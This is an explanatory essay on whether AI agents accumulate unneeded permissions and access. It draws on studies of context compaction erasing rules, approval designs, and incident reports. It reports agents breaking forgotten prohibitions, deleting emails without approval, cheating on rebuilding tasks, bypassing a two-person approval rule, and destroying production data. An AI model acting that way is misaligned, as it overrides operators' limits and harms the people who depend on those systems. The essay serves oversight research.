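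Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well their scheme would work, but the formula gives a sense of how much it could matter. For the agent in the third row, halving the number of mistaken gains would cut the average change from 57.5 units to 27.5. Leases that raised the chance of undoing a gain from 0.2 to 0.9 would cut the average change to 5 units. But leases also run out on access that the agent still needs, and each one it forgets to renew is a mistaken loss.

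## How long gains and losses last in practice

Symmetric errors still add up to growth if mistaken gains outlast mistaken losses. The longest records of surplus that people left in place come from ordinary software. For AI agents, the best measurements concern memory, because researchers can check which instructions survive each time an agent's software shortens its history. There is much less evidence about permissions, and no published study seems to have timed mistaken gains and mistaken losses in the same system.

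### Unused libraries and unneeded permissions

Java programs rely on libraries, which are packages of code written by other people. A project lists the libraries it needs, and a tool called Maven downloads them. If developers rewrite the only part of the program that used a library and forget to take the library off the list, it stays in the finished program and does nothing. Soto-Valero, Durieux and Baudry (2021), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Bloated Java Dependencies*, traced unused libraries through the histories of 435 projects. The number of unused libraries rose steadily over time. Of those that a project had listed directly, 89.2% remained unused in every later version.

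That percentage reflects how seldom unused libraries become useful again more than how seldom developers remove them, and Soto-Valero and colleagues took it as a sign that developers can safely delete them. The steady rise is better evidence that unused libraries persist, because it means that projects acquired them faster than they removed them. Developers even kept updating them, and 22% of library updates went to libraries that the program didn't use.

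Random error explains only part of this growth. Developers usually add a library on purpose, and the mistake is failing to remove it when it is no longer needed. Removing a library that the program still needs normally stops the program from compiling, so somebody fixes it quickly, often before anyone saves a new version. Histories of saved versions therefore contain few such losses to compare with the leftover libraries. The growth did not visibly level off, but it could still do so later if an unused library typically lasts longer than a project's recorded history.

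Phone apps provide a similar record for permissions. *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) followed Android's permission system from its start in 2008. Newer versions of apps tended to use more permissions, and a growing share of popular apps asked for more than they needed. Android also offered more permissions over time, mostly to give apps access to new hardware.

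Most of that growth was deliberate too, as phones gained new sensors and apps gained features that used them. The unneeded permissions look more like mistakes, although developers had some reason to keep them. In those years, users had to approve any update that asked for an extra permission, so dropping a permission and adding it back later was a nuisance.

A few years of a young platform's history can't show whether permissions level off. Android 11, released in 2020, began taking back sensitive permissions from apps that the user hadn't opened for a few months. This limits how long a mistaken grant lasts only if the user stops opening the app. An app opened every day can keep a permission it never uses.

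### Rules that vanish from an agent's memory

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent's software has a model summarise the history, and the agent continues from the summary alone. This is called compaction. The agent loses anything that is in neither the summary nor a file.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how compaction affects rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each session stated a rule, continued with ordinary work until the software compacted the history, and ended with a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never received the rule took the forbidden action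 in 47% of sessions, so on average a compacted rule still had some effect.

A judge model sorted 405 compacted sessions by whether the summary kept the rule. In some of these sessions, Chen had planted text to encourage the omission of the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 sessions whose summaries omitted it and in none of the 90 whose summaries kept it.

With a 300-word limit on the summary, 88% of rules survived, but with a 15-word limit only 23% did. Chen deliberately set a tight limit for the main experiment, so the 30% figure comes from a harsh setting. The choice of summariser also mattered. In a test on five tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's.

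Where the rule was stored mattered at least as much. Some software keeps the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, outside the part that it compacts. Compaction did not weaken rules in the system message, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rules arrived as a user's instruction, 45 when they arrived as a memory entry and 33 when they arrived as the output of a tool.

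Longer histories were harder to summarise faithfully. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted limits set by users into histories of about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 English words. Compaction preserved only 17% of the limits on average. Two methods that cut text out instead of writing a summary kept almost none. On even longer histories, GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the kind of history. With histories of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in one setting.

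These histories were partly artificial, because Wang and colleagues joined shorter records to reach the required length. The average chat history contained about 128 separate conversations, and it might be reasonable for a summariser to drop a limit that somebody set 100 conversations ago. But the problem also appeared with 126 limits that people had written into real software requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

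Their inbox experiment linked the forgotten limit to an irreversible action. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, had to suggest emails to delete, but the user told it not to act without approval. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but did so afterwards in 30. These included 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary had kept the instruction (8%) and 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Restoring a rule doesn't always restore the earlier behaviour, perhaps because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

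### Milder losses in real coding sessions

Forgetting looks less severe in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In 44 real sessions between programmers and the coding agent Claude Code, the paper found 269 instructions or limits that users had given before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a judge model from another developer.

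More than a third of the 269 were product requirements, such as a feature the user wanted, and summaries nearly always kept those. Without them, the preserved share falls to about 74%, still far above the results on GitHub requests. The real sessions involved different models and software, and the users' instructions were probably more closely related to the task than a limit inserted into an unrelated history.

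Runs often include more than one compaction, however. When Salle and colleagues set the software to compact every 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models they tested did so 15 to 28 times per run on average. In one set of long tasks, agents had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, going online or wrapping the original in new code. The instructions stated these three rules once, at the start. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary draws on the one before, so a missing rule stays missing unless somebody repeats it.

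The late figures are less certain, because few runs lasted that long. They may also reflect a change in the mix of models, since more of the later summaries come from models that compact often. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt had asked every model to preserve the user's constraints.

| Setting | Share of rules or limits kept |
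|---|---|
| Chen, summary of up to 300 words | 88% |
| Chen, summary of up to 15 words | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues, limits inserted into long histories | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues, limits from GitHub requests | at most 29% |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | 81% |
| Salle and colleagues, rebuilding task, first summary | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues, rebuilding task, tenth summary | 36% |

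A missing rule doesn't prove that an agent broke it. In the rebuilding tasks, cheating began before the first compaction, so forgetting can't have started it. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule might lead an agent to leave it out, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

### Prohibitions and other instructions

Forgetting would favour accumulation if agents lost prohibitions faster than other instructions, since prohibitions usually restrict what agents can use. Prohibitions may weaken even without compaction. According to Chen, Gamage (2026) found that they become less effective as a conversation gets longer, and attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text. Chen tried to separate this effect from compaction by giving GLM-5.1 an uncompacted history, and the model never broke the rule. That history was only 5,900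 tokens long, so the test is weak evidence about a history of 100,000 tokens.

Not all positive instructions last longer than prohibitions. In the coding sessions, summaries omitted 36.8% of users' instructions about what not to do or touch and only 6.2% of the product requirements, but they also omitted 35.9% of instructions about how to work. Many of these are positive, such as an instruction to run the tests before every change.

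A better dividing line is whether the agent can recover the instruction from somewhere else. If the user asks for a search box, the agent will find the half-built search box in the project's files. But no file records that the user wanted the tests to run first or a certain folder left alone. Salle and colleagues offer this explanation, and the tests with inserted limits partly support it, since instructions about process survived least often there too.

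Permissions also matter for accumulation, but none of these experiments counted them separately. A user might, for instance, tell the agent in conversation that it may use the test server. If summaries drop such permissions as often as they drop prohibitions, the agent will sometimes hold back from things it is allowed to do. Prohibitions are clearly lost faster than product requirements, but nobody has shown that they are lost faster than permissions.

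### A forgotten prohibition and a surviving login

Even if grants and prohibitions faded equally fast, the access is often stored somewhere that compaction doesn't affect. Suppose an agent has a login to a production database, the live one that customers use, and its user tells it to stop using that login. As long as the agent remembers the instruction, it has one fewer usable login, just as if somebody had deleted it. But the login is in a configuration file, while the prohibition exists only in the conversation. If the next summary omits the prohibition, the agent finds a working login in the file and doesn't know it was told not to use it.

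In the drift formula, this acts as a reversed loss, because the agent's usable access went down and came back up, although nobody decided to restore it. It resembles an agent restarting a server because it forgot having shut it down, except that the login never went away, so the agent does not have to do anything to get it back.

The effect can be large when operators correct mistaken gains by instruction. An agent with e = 0.05 has zero drift if its operators correct nine-tenths of its mistaken gains and nine-tenths of its mistaken losses. But the operators might correct losses by returning the missing resource and correct gains only by telling the agent not to use them. If 74% of those instructions survive, as in the coding sessions without the product requirements, the lasting r_G is 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.67, and the agent gains about 12 units per 1,000 steps. If only 36% survive, as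 after ten summaries in the rebuilding task, it gains about 29.

These rates come from different settings, so the results only illustrate the size of the effect. If operators removed the login itself, the agent could forget the removal without regaining access, though it might ask for the login again. A prohibition in the system message would also have survived in Chen's tests.

In the opposite case, an agent forgets it has a login, so its usable access falls. This loss probably doesn't last as long, because the agent may come across the login the next time it reads the file.

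### How long an approval lasts

Approvals and refusals can have different lifetimes by design. Claude Code asks its user before it runs most shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. The user can approve a single request or choose not to be asked again. According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing not to be asked again is permanent for that command in that project, while a similar approval for editing files lasts until the session ends. A refusal applies only to the current request. A lasting refusal requires adding a rule to the settings, which then overrides any approval.

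The difference matters if the agent keeps asking. Suppose it requests the same command 20 times over a month, and each time the user has a 10% chance of granting permanent approval, perhaps out of impatience. The agent then has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of having permanent approval by the end of the month. Nineteen refusals followed by one permanent approval leave the agent with the same access as an approval on the first day. This asymmetry requires only that approvals be easier to make permanent than refusals, not that the user be careless about removing them.

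Claims about whether people later withdraw such approvals rest mostly on impressions. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) says that users rarely revoke permissions they granted under a deadline, so policies become too permissive over time, which is known as privilege creep. The paper cites earlier work for this and doesn't measure it. The claim is plausible, but "rarely" could mean one in five or one in 500. If an agent gained 2 unneeded permissions a week and each had a 1% chance of being removed each week, the total would level off at 200. With a 0.1% chance, it would level off at 2,000, after decades.

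A survey of research on agents with lasting memory helps explain the shortage of numbers. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on what such agents store between tasks, including memories, credentials and permissions. They found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it or giving it up. They call rollback, the ability to undo the effects of something stored, the rarest capability. They also warn that a saved credential can grant access long after the user meant it to expire.

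The survey describes what researchers study, which is a poor guide to how long grants last in products that people use. A company may have a good system for withdrawing access that nobody has written a paper about. According to the survey, deleting a record often only stops the agent from retrieving it, while summaries made from the record still contain the information, so an agent can keep data it gained by mistake even after the record is deleted.

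### Authority that outlives its purpose

Some reported real-world failures involve access that lasted too long. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao et al., 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. It labels 44 of the incidents, about 6%, as cases where permission or authority given for one purpose had spread into broader activities.

Microsoft's assistant Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 GitHub projects after their owners had made them private, because its stored copy had not changed. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions when it received a bug to fix, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt an environment, taking a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened the review requirements only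 after the outage.

Of the 44 incidents, 28 involved agents that did much of their work without a person taking part. That is 12% of the 242 incidents in the collection that involved such agents, compared with 4% of the other 453. The collection reflects what journalists and the public reported, and the researchers draw no conclusion from differences in the counts, though it would be natural for authority to outlast its purpose more often when nobody is watching each step. The researchers also checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection.

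These incidents don't show whether gains outlast losses. None of the 12 categories covers access that an agent lost too soon, and an agent that stops working because its login expired is unlikely to appear in a public database of harms. The reports also don't consistently record when an agent received access and when somebody took it away, and an operator would need both times to estimate how long access lasts. They do show that agents sometimes keep access long enough to cause serious damage.

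### The claim of a capability ratchet

Some agents can write tools and save them for later use. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that this produces an irreversible "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the agent's library through all later versions. If that were true, r_G for tools would be practically zero.

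This argument is not backed by any measurement of how long tools last. It also covers only tools that prove useful, and a tool that nobody uses might well be deleted in a clear-out. Stronger support for persistence comes from two open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes. Lin and colleagues report that neither has any expiry date or gradual forgetting for the skills and memories it saves, so an unneeded skill stays until a person or the agent deletes it. How often that happens is unknown, but counting the additions and deletions in a few long-running installations would largely answer the question.

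Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, describes a related "ratchet problem" and tests it on a small scale. An agent that can edit its own instructions may act on the edited version and save memories based on it. If somebody later restores the original instructions, those memories remain and may continue to influence the agent, so the restoration achieves less the longer it is delayed.

In the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini began with a description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that favoured short, decisive answers, and let the agent save memories from conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence. A judge model then scored how strongly the decisive style appeared in answers to five difficult workplace questions. The score was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, and 7.0 with the new description and the memories.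 When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the score was 5.4, so about 68% of the change remained.

The result shows that undoing a visible change can leave its effects in place, which matters to an operator who removes a permission without checking what the agent saved while the permission was active. It is much weaker evidence of a ratchet in capabilities, because the agent gained no tools or access and only its style of answering changed. The memories also recorded that users liked quick answers, so the agent may have been following their preferences. To rule this out, the experiment would have needed an agent that saved similar memories while it still had its original description.

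### Whether a surplus lasts because nobody notices it

The usual explanation for why losses are reversed sooner than gains is that people repair losses because losses break tasks, but overlook surpluses. Some parts of this explanation have better evidence than others.

There is some indirect evidence that a surplus goes unnoticed. When Salle and colleagues varied how early the software compacted, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on the long tasks. Yet GPT-5.4's summaries in the rebuilding task omitted an average of 1.76 of the three rules. Anyone judging those agents by their scores would have missed the problem. The summaries lacked rules rather than containing surplus permissions, but the effect is similar, because an agent without the rule against going online has more freedom than its operators intended.

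Wang and colleagues' collection of incidents includes a case of an excess permission. A company called PocketOS used an access token, a kind of password for programs, to manage its internet addresses. Apparently nobody had noticed that the token could also be used to delete the company's live data. A coding agent working on a routine task used it to delete the production database and all its backups of one kind in about nine seconds. The excess permission came to light only because of this loss. It had presumably done no harm until then, so nobody had a reason to look for it.

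Surpluses that cost money or interrupt work are easier to notice. An idle server appears on the next month's bill, and a full disk stops other jobs. If this explanation is right, agents should accumulate permissions, logins and small files more readily than computing power.

The evidence that people repair losses is weaker than it first seems. When a missing library stops a Java program from compiling, the obvious response is to put it back, but an agent may find a way around the problem instead. In ToolPrivBench, agents often switched to a needlessly powerful tool after a less powerful one failed. If an agent replaces a lost login with a more powerful one, the loss has led to a gain instead of a repair, and holdings would grow faster than the drift formula predicts from r_L alone.

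Many losses also last a long time, since people notice a missing resource only when a task needs it. Suppose an agent gains 2 permissions and loses 2 others by mistake each week, and access reviews remove each surplus permission after 13 weeks on average. If tasks need each lost permission about once a week, somebody restores it after about a week, and the agent settles at 2 × (13 − 1) = 24 permissions above its intended level. If tasks need each one about once every 13 weeks, gains and losses last equally long, and the agent stays at its intended level on average. If tasks need each one about once a year, the agent settles 2 × (52 − 13) = 78 permissions below that level, provided it had that many to lose.

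So the explanation predicts accumulation only for resources that are used more often than they are reviewed. It also predicts that agents will tend to lose things that people need only in emergencies, such as the key for restoring a backup. An operator who sees many unused permissions might wrongly conclude that the agent only gains resources, because nobody will notice the losses until the first emergency.

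Direct evidence would require timing both kinds of mistake in a working system. A company could grant 50 agents a harmless permission that they don't need and remove from another 50 a harmless permission that they do need, then record when a person or program corrects each change. The removals should cover resources used at different frequencies, from hourly to yearly, because removing only everyday resources would make losses look far shorter than they are. The staff who manage the agents shouldn't know about the experiment in advance, or they would look for surpluses that they would normally overlook. The company should count any change still uncorrected when the test ends as lasting at least that long. Leaving these changes out would shorten the average for surpluses most, since surpluses are the most likely to remain.
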